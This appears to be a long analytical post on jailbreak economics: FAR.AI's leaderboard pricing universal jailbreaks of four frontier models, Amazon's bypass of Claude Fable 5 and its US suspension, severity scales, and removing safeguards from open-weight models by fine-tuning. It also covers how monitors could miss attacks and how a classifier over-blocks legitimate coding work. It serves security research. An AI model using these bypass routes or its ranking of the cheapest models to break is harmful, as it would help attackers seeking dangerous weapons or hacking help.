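Suppose the reward is $20,000 and an expert values their time at $100 an hour. If payment is certain, the search is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 200 hours on average. If the expert sees only a 50% chance that the developer will accept the jailbreak as universal, the limit falls to 100 hours. An unclaimed reward would then be evidence only that finding a universal jailbreak costs more than $10,000. A strict or unclear definition of "universal" weakens the evidence by lowering the chance of acceptance.

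A reward can also go unclaimed because people who succeed prefer to sell or use what they find, as with Apple's Gatekeeper bounty. Government testers don't claim rewards either, because they report directly to the developer.

An unclaimed reward is most informative when it exceeds what other buyers would pay, has been open for a long time and has attracted people known to be good at this work. Anthropic's later public channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks does not fully meet any of these conditions. It pays nothing, so a lack of reports would not establish a minimum cost of finding a jailbreak.

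Recorded hours are better evidence than an unclaimed reward because they show that people did search. Developers could make them more useful by publishing how many people took part, how experienced they were and how long the most persistent kept trying. A small trial with skilled experts could provide better evidence than a large open one. If experts of AISI's standard spent 21 hours on a model without finding a universal jailbreak, that would rule out a mean discovery time of seven hours with 95% confidence under the constant-rate model.

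## The FAR.AI leaderboard: a dollar price for each model

Hours of expert work are hard to compare between models when each developer picks its own testers and definition of a universal jailbreak. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against leading models from four developers and estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

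### The same attacks for every model

FAR.AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers gathered 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into attacks. They tried 1,500 "variants" out of more than 100 million possible combinations. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

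Each variant stays the same regardless of how the model responds. The researchers left out adaptive attacks, which change the prompt after each refusal, because running them on every request would have cost too much.

There are 360 test requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. In each domain, half of the requests ask for dangerous technical details without giving a reason, and half openly state a harmful purpose. A variant counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of a domain's requests, or 54 of 72. A variant that worked on all 36 requests that give no reason would still have to work on at least 18 of the 36 openly malicious ones.

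Trying every variant on every request would have taken over two million conversations across the four models, so the researchers discarded weak variants early, separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

Automated judges accepted an answer only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. They did not check whether the details were correct, so a jailbreak that made the model's answers worse could still count as a success.

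The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with human ones on 600 answers. The judges missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures. If those errors were spread evenly, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues would give a measured success rate of 0.764α + 0.023(1 − α), where α is the true rate. A variant would then need a true rate of about 98% to reach the 75% bar, so FAR.AI probably missed some jailbreaks that an attacker would find useful.

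### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average spending per jailbreak, random variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Each jailbreak in the table works in at least one domain. An attacker choosing variants at random would have to try about 16 on average to find one for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the red-teamer's variants, the averages fall to 1.3 and 2.2. The red-teamer did not tailor the variants to any model and mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively.

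Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every variant, even though the researchers ran them at a medium reasoning level in the first stage and models are generally easier to jailbreak when they reason less. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every variant. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in only one of the five domains, biology, where the number of universal jailbreaks among the expert variants fell from ten to none.

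Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave gave two reasons. Developers started with biology, and safeguards take about a year to prepare. Dangerous questions are also easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry, where the names of the weapons are public and the sensitive part, manufacturing, overlaps with ordinary industry. Gleave doesn't accept this difficulty as a full excuse, because half of the test requests state a harmful purpose. Models refused nearly all of those requests without a jailbreak, but with one they complied about as easily as they did with the technical requests.

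The judges' errors may explain part of the biology result. They missed a third of the real successes in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% and fail the test. But the ten jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 passed, which suggests that the misses clustered in certain kinds of answer.

### How FAR.AI calculates a price

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and works through the variants in random order. The attacker screens each variant on eight requests. If at least four succeed, the attacker tries the variant on more requests, up to 103 in all, to confirm that it is universal, and stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost in one domain is roughly

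price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × correction for near-duplicates.

The price per attempt is what the developer charges for one exchange with the model, averaged over the variants.

The average number of attempts per variant is 8 + s × (103 − 8), where s is the share of variants that survive the screen. The researchers chose 103 because a smaller test would produce too many errors. With 103 attempts, the test wrongly accepts a variant with a true success rate of 75% about 5% of the time, and correctly accepts one with a rate of 85% about 80% of the time.

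The number of variants tried is the pool's size divided by the number expected to pass both tests. If one in 100 passes, the attacker tries 100 on average.

The correction for near-duplicates raises the price when the successful variants are similar. Ten successful variants may exploit ten different weaknesses, or one weakness in ten slightly different ways. The researchers measure the similarity of two variants by the share of techniques they have in common.

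Suppose, for example, that an attempt costs $0.02 and one variant in ten survives the screen, so the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per variant. One variant in 100 is universal, and the correction for near-duplicates is 2. The expected cost is then

$0.02 × 17.5 × 100 × 2 = $70.

An attacker who skipped the screen and made all 103 attempts with every variant would pay $412. In FAR.AI's own results, skipping the screen multiplies the cost by 5 to 11.

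The correction for near-duplicates is the hardest term to justify. If one variant in 100 works and the attacker picks at random, finding one that works takes about 100 tries on average, whether or not the working variants resemble each other. Resemblance does make that estimate less certain. Without the correction, the cost in the example is $35. Resemblance matters more after the developer responds, because blocking one shared technique could disable all ten variants at once.

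### Why FAR.AI has two sets of prices

The formula gives these estimates for each domain:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
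| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The headline figures of $58 and $278 come from a simpler calculation, which divides FAR.AI's total spending on random variants by the number of universal jailbreaks those variants produced. By that measure, a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for hacking cost $24, according to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The formula gives $206 for the same model and domain.

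The formula produces higher prices because it assumes an attacker who wants more certainty. This attacker tests a promising variant on up to 103 requests, more than the 72 that FAR.AI had in each domain. A borderline variant that succeeds on exactly 75% of requests would often fail this longer test, so the formula counts it as only slightly more than a third of a jailbreak, while the simple average counts it as one. The correction for near-duplicates raises the price further.

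A real attacker may not need that certainty. Someone with ten particular questions can ask them without learning whether the jailbreak would work on 75% of a long list. The simple average may be more accurate for that person.

The $58 figure is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain. FAR.AI overstated this result in its launch post, where it wrote that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". Random search found no jailbreaks for biology, and the most versatile jailbreak that Gleave recalled worked in four domains.

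FAR.AI also says the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. That is true if $58 is compared with the $14,200 bound. When both prices come from the formula, breaking Fable 5 costs at least 69 to 139 times as much as breaking Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than their prices. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen from 3 to 30 requests, Gemini's median price across the domains rose from $285 to $979 and Grok's from $122 to $323, but Grok was always the cheapest model and Gemini the second cheapest.

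### What $14,200 means for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

No variant was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula would divide by zero. The researchers use the rule of three instead. If 1,000 random variants all fail, the share that works is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker should expect to try at least 330 to find one that works. FAR.AI puts the cost of trying that many at $14,200.

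The bound means that if a universal jailbreak exists among the possible combinations, an attacker who searches for it at random with this toolkit should expect to spend at least that much. There may still be many to find. If 0.1% of 100 million combinations worked, there would be 100,000 working jailbreaks.

The $14,200 figure is also a lower bound on the average cost of success, so some attackers would spend less, although the researchers write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" that much. If the average were exactly $14,200 and each variant had the same chance of working, about one attacker in ten would succeed before spending $1,500.

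Another problem with the calculation is that FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 bound whether or not the attacker screens variants first. Screening should make failure much cheaper, because a variant that fails the screen takes 8 attempts instead of 103. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who skips the screen, and almost no variant passes it, the bound for the attacker who screens should be nearer $1,100. The bound is also identical for all four models, although the price per attempt is supposed to be specific to each model. The $14,200 figure is therefore better read as a common ceiling on what this test could measure. It can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to break for biology than Grok 4.5.

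Even at $1,100, the two strongest models would cost more than the most expensive successful search in the table, which was $581.

### Costs and attacks outside the estimate

FAR.AI counts only what an attacker pays to use the model. Its formula leaves out the cost of acquiring the toolkit, the attacker's labor and any lost accounts. The researchers say their figures are useful for comparing models but are not absolute prices, and FAR.AI adds in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that nobody would pay these amounts on a market.

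For the weaker models, the unmeasured costs could easily exceed the measured ones. At an assumed $100 an hour, $58 pays for 35 minutes of work. If one person took a month (160 hours) to build a similar toolkit, the labour would cost $16,000. But an attacker with the red-teamer's experience would hardly need the toolkit, since most of the hand-picked variants worked on Grok 4.5.

Account closures could raise the attacker's cost even more. The $70 example involves 3,500 harmful requests after correcting for near-duplicates. If the developer closed each account after 50 of them, the attacker would need 70 accounts. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that bans are a weak defence today because resellers sell new accounts cheaply, and suggested requiring a minimum deposit instead of checking identities. If the attacker lost a $100 deposit with each closed account, the search would cost $7,070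 instead of $70.

Adaptive attacks, however, lower the price, especially for the strongest models. An expert who learns from each refusal does not have to try hundreds of unrelated variants. In UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6, many universal jailbreaks for hacking took hours to develop. AISI also broke GPT-5.5, another model on which all 1,500 of FAR.AI's variants failed, in six hours. At $100 an hour, that is $600, about 4% of $14,200.

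These results are compatible because FAR.AI's bound applies only to fixed variants chosen at random, while AISI's experts adapted their attacks and could see how the safeguards responded. Gleave says a universal jailbreak of the strongest models takes FAR.AI's own people weeks. Two 40-hour weeks at the same rate would cost $8,000, which is still below the $14,200 bound, so the bound is not a minimum price for a skilled attacker on either model.

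Attackers may also be getting less for their money. Gleave says the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI now finds in these models often have drawbacks, such as a high risk of detection by the developer's monitoring. Heavy use exposes a jailbreak, as it does a zero-day, and Gleave says developers can then quickly retrain their external monitors. After a decade of expecting attackers to win, Gleave now thinks defenders have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed help over a long conversation, because the attacker has to keep the model answering for thousands of words without triggering any monitor.

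Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the models released since July, but it measures the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds, not the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In November 2026, this chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini was again easier to jailbreak, but the fourfold difference in success rates can't be compared directly with July's difference in search costs.

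### A minimum standard

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to use up-to-date safeguards that prevent known or easily discovered attacks, of the kind FAR.AI tested, from reliably extracting dangerous help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet the standard. Meeting it does not make a model secure, because it does not cover adaptive attacks or harms outside the five domains.

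FAR.AI set the standard at a level that other companies already reach with published methods. It recommends monitoring in several layers, covering the user's messages, the model's answers, its written reasoning and its internal signals. If limited to one layer, Gleave would choose a monitor that reads the reasoning, because even a jailbroken model usually writes there what it is about to do. Gleave is more cautious about monitors based on internal signals. They take little computing power to run, but those that rely on the same signals may miss the same attacks.

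A low price is therefore partly a developer's choice. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, and suggests that governments could require that standard when they buy AI systems.

### The cheapest capable model sets the price

An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 instead. Let Cᵢ be the cost of jailbreaking model i and Aᵢ its ability at the attacker's task. If the task requires an ability of at least T, the attacker's price is

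P(T) = the lowest Cᵢ among the models with Aᵢ ≥ T.

Suppose all four models are capable of helping with a particular explosive. At FAR.AI's prices, an attacker would pay $164, the price of jailbreaking Grok 4.5, the cheapest of the four. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times as expensive to jailbreak, the attacker would still pay $164. If SpaceXAI made Grok as expensive to jailbreak as Fable 5, the price would rise only to $316, because Gemini 3.1 Pro would then be the cheapest. Grok and Gemini would both have to become harder to jailbreak before the price reached thousands of dollars.

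FAR.AI's slogan that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model" is true only of models that are good enough for the attacker's task. If only Fable 5 can do what an attacker wants, the attacker has to pay the price of jailbreaking it, so its safeguards provide protection until a poorly guarded model becomes as capable. Gleave estimates that other developers are probably three to six months behind OpenAI in the kind of hacking ability OpenAI's agents have shown.

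The formula also assumes that attackers know which model is cheapest to jailbreak and are willing to switch to it. Some will give up after a few refusals or attract attention while trying different models. A public ranking makes the search easier for attackers, though customers and governments can also use it to see which companies to press. FAR.AI withheld details of the successful jailbreaks from the public report and gave the developers a full version before publication.

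### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are not on the July ranking, although FAR.AI tests the leading ones. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI's team had never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one, and that it was still working out a fair standard for them. A summary of Davies's talk on AISI's work describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. If a closed model takes five hours, that would mean about 20 minutes for an open-weight one.

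Attackers can often jailbreak a model with prompts alone. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that low-skilled attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. FAR.AI itself used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its tests and to produce the answers it used to build the judges' checklists.

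Better training could make such prompts less effective, but someone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune it, or train it further, until it no longer refuses. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reported that the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model were easy to remove, as were those of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, closed models that their developers allowed customers to fine-tune. A closed model can therefore share part of this weakness if its developer sells fine-tuning, although the developer can withdraw that service.

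Fine-tuning a large model takes time and hardware. Gleave says FAR.AI usually needs at least a few weeks to prepare its systems for a new open-weight model, and the work requires a minimum number of graphics processors. This discourages casual attackers but not well-funded ones. Only one person has to do the work, because anyone can copy the altered model afterwards.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor conversations, close accounts or recall copies people have already downloaded. Releasing a safer version affects only those who choose to switch to it. Once an attacker has removed the safeguards, they pay only for the computing needed to run the model.

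This lowers P(T) for every task that open-weight models do well enough, whatever the closed developers do. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* roughly compares models' hacking ability by giving each one 100 practice targets to break into. The benchmark comes from a company that also sells training material for AI security. In November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, solved 12 targets, the same number as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models may have scored lower because they refused, so the two may not be equally skilled. If they are, an attacker who needs that level of skill has no reason to pay for a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol.

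### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Developers can instead remove dangerous material from a model's training data. A jailbreak can then extract less dangerous knowledge, and fine-tuning the model to stop refusing does not supply what is missing. Gleave considers this the most promising approach for open-weight models in the short term and says OpenAI used it for its GPT-OSS models. An attacker could still train the model on the missing material, but Gleave expects that to require far more data than removing refusals, perhaps hundreds of billions of tokens. Most developers have been reluctant to try this approach because initial training is by far the most expensive stage, so a mistake there is costly.

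Hacking is probably one of the hardest subjects to remove, because much of the skill is ordinary programming. Gleave notes that writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is not very different from writing an operating system driver. Very few users would miss research on anthrax, but a model that knew too little about software to attack it would be of little use to programmers or defenders. Gleave says that after one of OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because the closed ones refused to help.

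## The Fable 5 suspension and the scoring of jailbreak severity

In June 2026 the US government had to judge a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without any estimate of its price. FAR.AI's leaderboard came out a month later, and governments and AI developers had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Officials learned of the bypass on a Thursday evening, and by Friday night nobody could use the model.

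### From launch to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

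Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) recounts that the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have broken Fable 5. In its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced only harmless answers or minor findings. This comes close to denying Pliny's claim, though the statement does not name Pliny.

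Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of June 11 about its researchers' report on how they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter imposing export controls followed at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

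On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after what CyberScoop described as weeks of negotiation. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new safety classifier.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's report. Moussouris runs Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a fix works. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and calls the export controls "misguided".

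Anthropic described one of the results as code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts probably describe the same kind of output, since a script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack.

The company then tested weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested reproduced the exploit, even the small Haiku 4.5. A jailbreak's value to an attacker depends on how much more it provides than they could get without it. On Anthropic's evidence, this one provided nothing more, so it had no value to an attacker even though it took almost no effort to use.

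### The case for caution

According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Officials were therefore worried about everything the model could do, while Anthropic pointed to how little the jailbreak had produced.

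The best argument for the government is that Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted. If weaker models can find every flaw in a test, the strongest model cannot outscore them, even if it is much better at finding difficult ones. Anthropic's comparison shows that Amazon's report contained no evidence of a dangerous capability gain, but not that the same approach would have failed on a difficult, unknown flaw. Officials also had reason to think that more serious jailbreaks were possible. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

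A suspension is also easier to reverse than a cyberattack. Let p be the probability that leaving the model online leads to a serious attack, L the damage from that attack, S the daily cost of a suspension and d its length in days. If suspending the model would prevent the attack, it is worthwhile when

p × L > S × d.

With invented figures of $10 billion for L and $10 million a day for S, a three-day suspension makes sense if p is above 0.3%, and a 19-day suspension makes sense if p is above 1.9%. The argument therefore supports a short pause for testing much better than a long one.

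Anthropic's response may have made a pause harder to avoid. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays this account and a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though the basis for that suspicion was unclear.

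### Why the existence of a bypass says so little

The weak point in the government's case is p. Finding a narrow bypass hardly changes the probability of a serious weakness, because testers find narrow bypasses in almost every model. Suppose 5% of models have a serious weakness, and testers find a narrow bypass in all of those and in 95% of the others. Once they have found one, the probability of a serious weakness is

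0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95),

or about 5.2%. The discovery has raised it by a quarter of a percentage point.

Trying the same approach on flaws that only Mythos can find would be much more informative. If it worked on 80% of seriously weak models and 2% of the others, a success would raise the probability that a model is seriously weak from 5% to 68%. Researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, later tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

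Anthropic argued that suspending models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In practice, the government applied this standard to only one company. Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak than Fable 5 in FAR.AI's July tests, yet only Fable 5 had been suspended. Officials could reply that Grok's hacking ability was below the Mythos threshold. But that reply makes capability gain the deciding factor, and Amazon's report contained no evidence of a capability gain.

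Such a standard also gives developers poor incentives. A company that could lose its product over any bypass has reason to discourage outsiders from looking for one, and to block whatever they report even if it is harmless. The same effort would do more to stop attackers if it went into making universal jailbreaks harder to develop.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

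Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes, which correspond closely to the terms of the break-even condition: the value of each use (v), the number of uses (N), the cost per use (u) and the one-time cost of obtaining the jailbreak (D).

| Axis | What assessors ask | Economic equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Higher v |
| Breadth | On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work? | Higher N |
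| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill turn the technique into a working attack? | Lower u |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Lower D |

The match is imperfect. Some of the work of turning a jailbreak into an attack is done only once, so it belongs in D. Breadth also differs from the number of uses. A jailbreak that helps exploit only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if millions of computers have that vulnerability.

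Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. Addition can be reasonable on a scale like this, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. But it also lets a high score on one axis offset low scores on the others. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might give a top expert a devastating attack on one system, while the second might give modest help to many people.

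Assessors can correct for this by raising the final level, for example when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or when the developer can't fix the problem soon. They may not lower it, which limits a developer's ability to play down a jailbreak of its own model. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been. Whoever judges capability gain can therefore settle the whole result by scoring it as zero.

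The score for Amazon's bypass depends heavily on that judgement. On Anthropic's evidence, its capability gain was zero, which makes it CJS-0. If an assessor gave it even one point for capability gain, the other axes would count, and a bypass that Fortune (2026) described as three simple words would presumably score high on ease and discoverability. Using the scale in June would have clarified the question Anthropic and the government were arguing about without resolving it.

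### The same jailbreak at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, they would have gained a way into a huge number of systems, so the jailbreak would rate as severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is rated CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero.

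Suppose knowing about the flaw was worth $1 million to an attacker in 2021. The jailbreak was worth the full $1 million because the attacker had no other way to find the flaw. Today a free scanner finds the same flaw, so the jailbreak is worth nothing, although the model's answer is identical.

A severity rating therefore needs a date. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. If they do, a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe even if Anthropic fixes nothing. A rating can also rise, for example when someone publishes a technique its discoverer had kept secret.

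Anthropic's other examples, reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), mark the ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### Rival scales

Anthropic still calls the CJS scale an early draft. Four days before the export controls ended, CNAS, a US think tank, had proposed its own severity assessment, to be run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. Three of its axes roughly match the CJS scale's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, has no separate axis on the CJS scale and measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself.

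The bug-bounty programme 0DIN uses a formula to score jailbreaks from 0 to 10. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 40% of the score depends on how many developers and models a jailbreak affects, and the rest depends on how well it adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works only on the most capable model loses most of that 40%, even though it may give attackers the largest capability gain.

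The newsletter Resilient Cyber favours giving control of these scales to an independent body, because customers would doubt a severity score controlled by the companies whose products it rates. One such body is OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter also points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's systems than in a customer service chatbot, a difference that a single rating per jailbreak can't capture.

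### Severity and the probability of an attack

Anthropic modeled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The CVSS base score reflects how much damage a flaw could do and how easy it is to exploit, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. A second system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

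Someone deciding which flaw to fix first needs to know both how severe each one is and how likely it is to be exploited. Suppose flaw A would cause $1 million of damage and has a 0.1% chance of being exploited this month, while flaw B would cause $100,000 and has a 30% chance. The expected loss is $1,000 for A and $30,000 for B, so B should be fixed first even though A is more severe. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that prioritise by EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work that CVSS requires.

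The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) acted on evidence of this kind in 2021. *BOD 22-01*, its order to federal agencies, reported that attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of all publicly listed flaws. Many flaws rated critical had never been used, while some of the most damaging attacks combined several lower-rated ones. Of the flaws attackers did exploit, they were using 42% on the day the flaw became public and 75% within 28 days. CISA therefore began publishing a list of flaws known to be exploited and gave agencies two weeks to fix most new entries.

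On June 10, 2026, two days before the Fable 5 export controls, CISA stopped requiring agencies to use CVSS to set priorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Agencies now consider whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the whole attack, and how much control it would give them. CISA (2026) also warned in its announcement that AI may further shorten the time between a fix and an attack.

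Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. CISA found that only 1% of the agencies' flaws fell into this group and that more than 60% could wait for the next system update, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. The deadlines take effect on December 7, 2026, so there are no results yet. One security executive asked who would ensure that agencies do real risk assessments.

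In the same week that CISA told agencies to concentrate on the few flaws attackers were likely to use, another part of the government took Fable 5 offline over a bypass with no confirmed misuse. By CISA's logic, the suspected use by a Chinese-linked group was potentially the most important fact in the case, and the one that most needed checking.

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of EPSS, which depends on records of real attacks. AI developers could collect such records more easily than software makers can, because every prompt to a closed model passes through the developer's servers. After somebody reports a jailbreak, the developer could search its logs for earlier uses of the technique and publish how many accounts had tried it. When the controls began, Anthropic's 30-day record of Fable 5 traffic would have covered the entire time the model had been public.

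### What stronger safeguards cost defenders

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how much harder other jailbreaks have become. Anthropic also conceded that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it did not say how much more often. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

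These errors are hard to avoid because the same request can help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic lists fixing simple or already known vulnerabilities as a benign use and developing exploits as a high-risk one. Amazon's researchers started by asking for fixes and ended up with something close to an exploit. Fable 5 already had a wider safety margin than Anthropic's earlier models, meaning that it blocked more requests that were probably innocent, and the new classifier blocked even more. Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 about the academic literature while researching an article on jailbreaks and was switched to Opus 4.8.

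Because attackers are rare among users, tightening a classifier can block many more legitimate requests than malicious ones, even if the false positive rate rises only slightly. Suppose 100 out of a million coding requests come from attackers, and a stricter classifier catches 99% of those instead of 90% but blocks 3% of legitimate requests instead of 1%. It stops nine more malicious requests and blocks about 20,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 2,200 for each extra malicious request stopped. If each false positive costs a user $1 in lost time, the change is worthwhile when stopping a malicious request prevents more than about $2,200 of harm on average. At $50 per false positive, the threshold is about $111,000. Blocking a technique that gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere prevents almost no harm, so it does not justify any increase in false positives.

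Moussouris made a similar objection after the model returned, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argued that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have to accept the weaker model whenever a filter blocks their work. Attackers can meanwhile use foreign and open-weight models. She also expected other US developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid facing export controls themselves.

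Her argument is in some tension with Anthropic's evidence. If Opus 4.8 finds the same routine flaws as Fable 5, defenders whom the classifier sends to Opus lose some time but little ability. They lose much more when the classifier blocks work on difficult flaws that only the strongest model can find, but a jailbreak would also help attackers most with those flaws. Verifying users' identities could ease this conflict. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

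## Copied prompts: one discovery, many users

The main objection to judging safeguards by the cost of discovering a jailbreak is that anyone who has the prompt can share the text for free. On Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak becomes more serious once someone publishes it, because other attackers no longer have to find it themselves.

In the break-even condition, one attacker spreads the discovery cost D over many uses. If n people instead share the jailbreak and each uses it once at a cost of u, the average cost per person is

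D/n + u.

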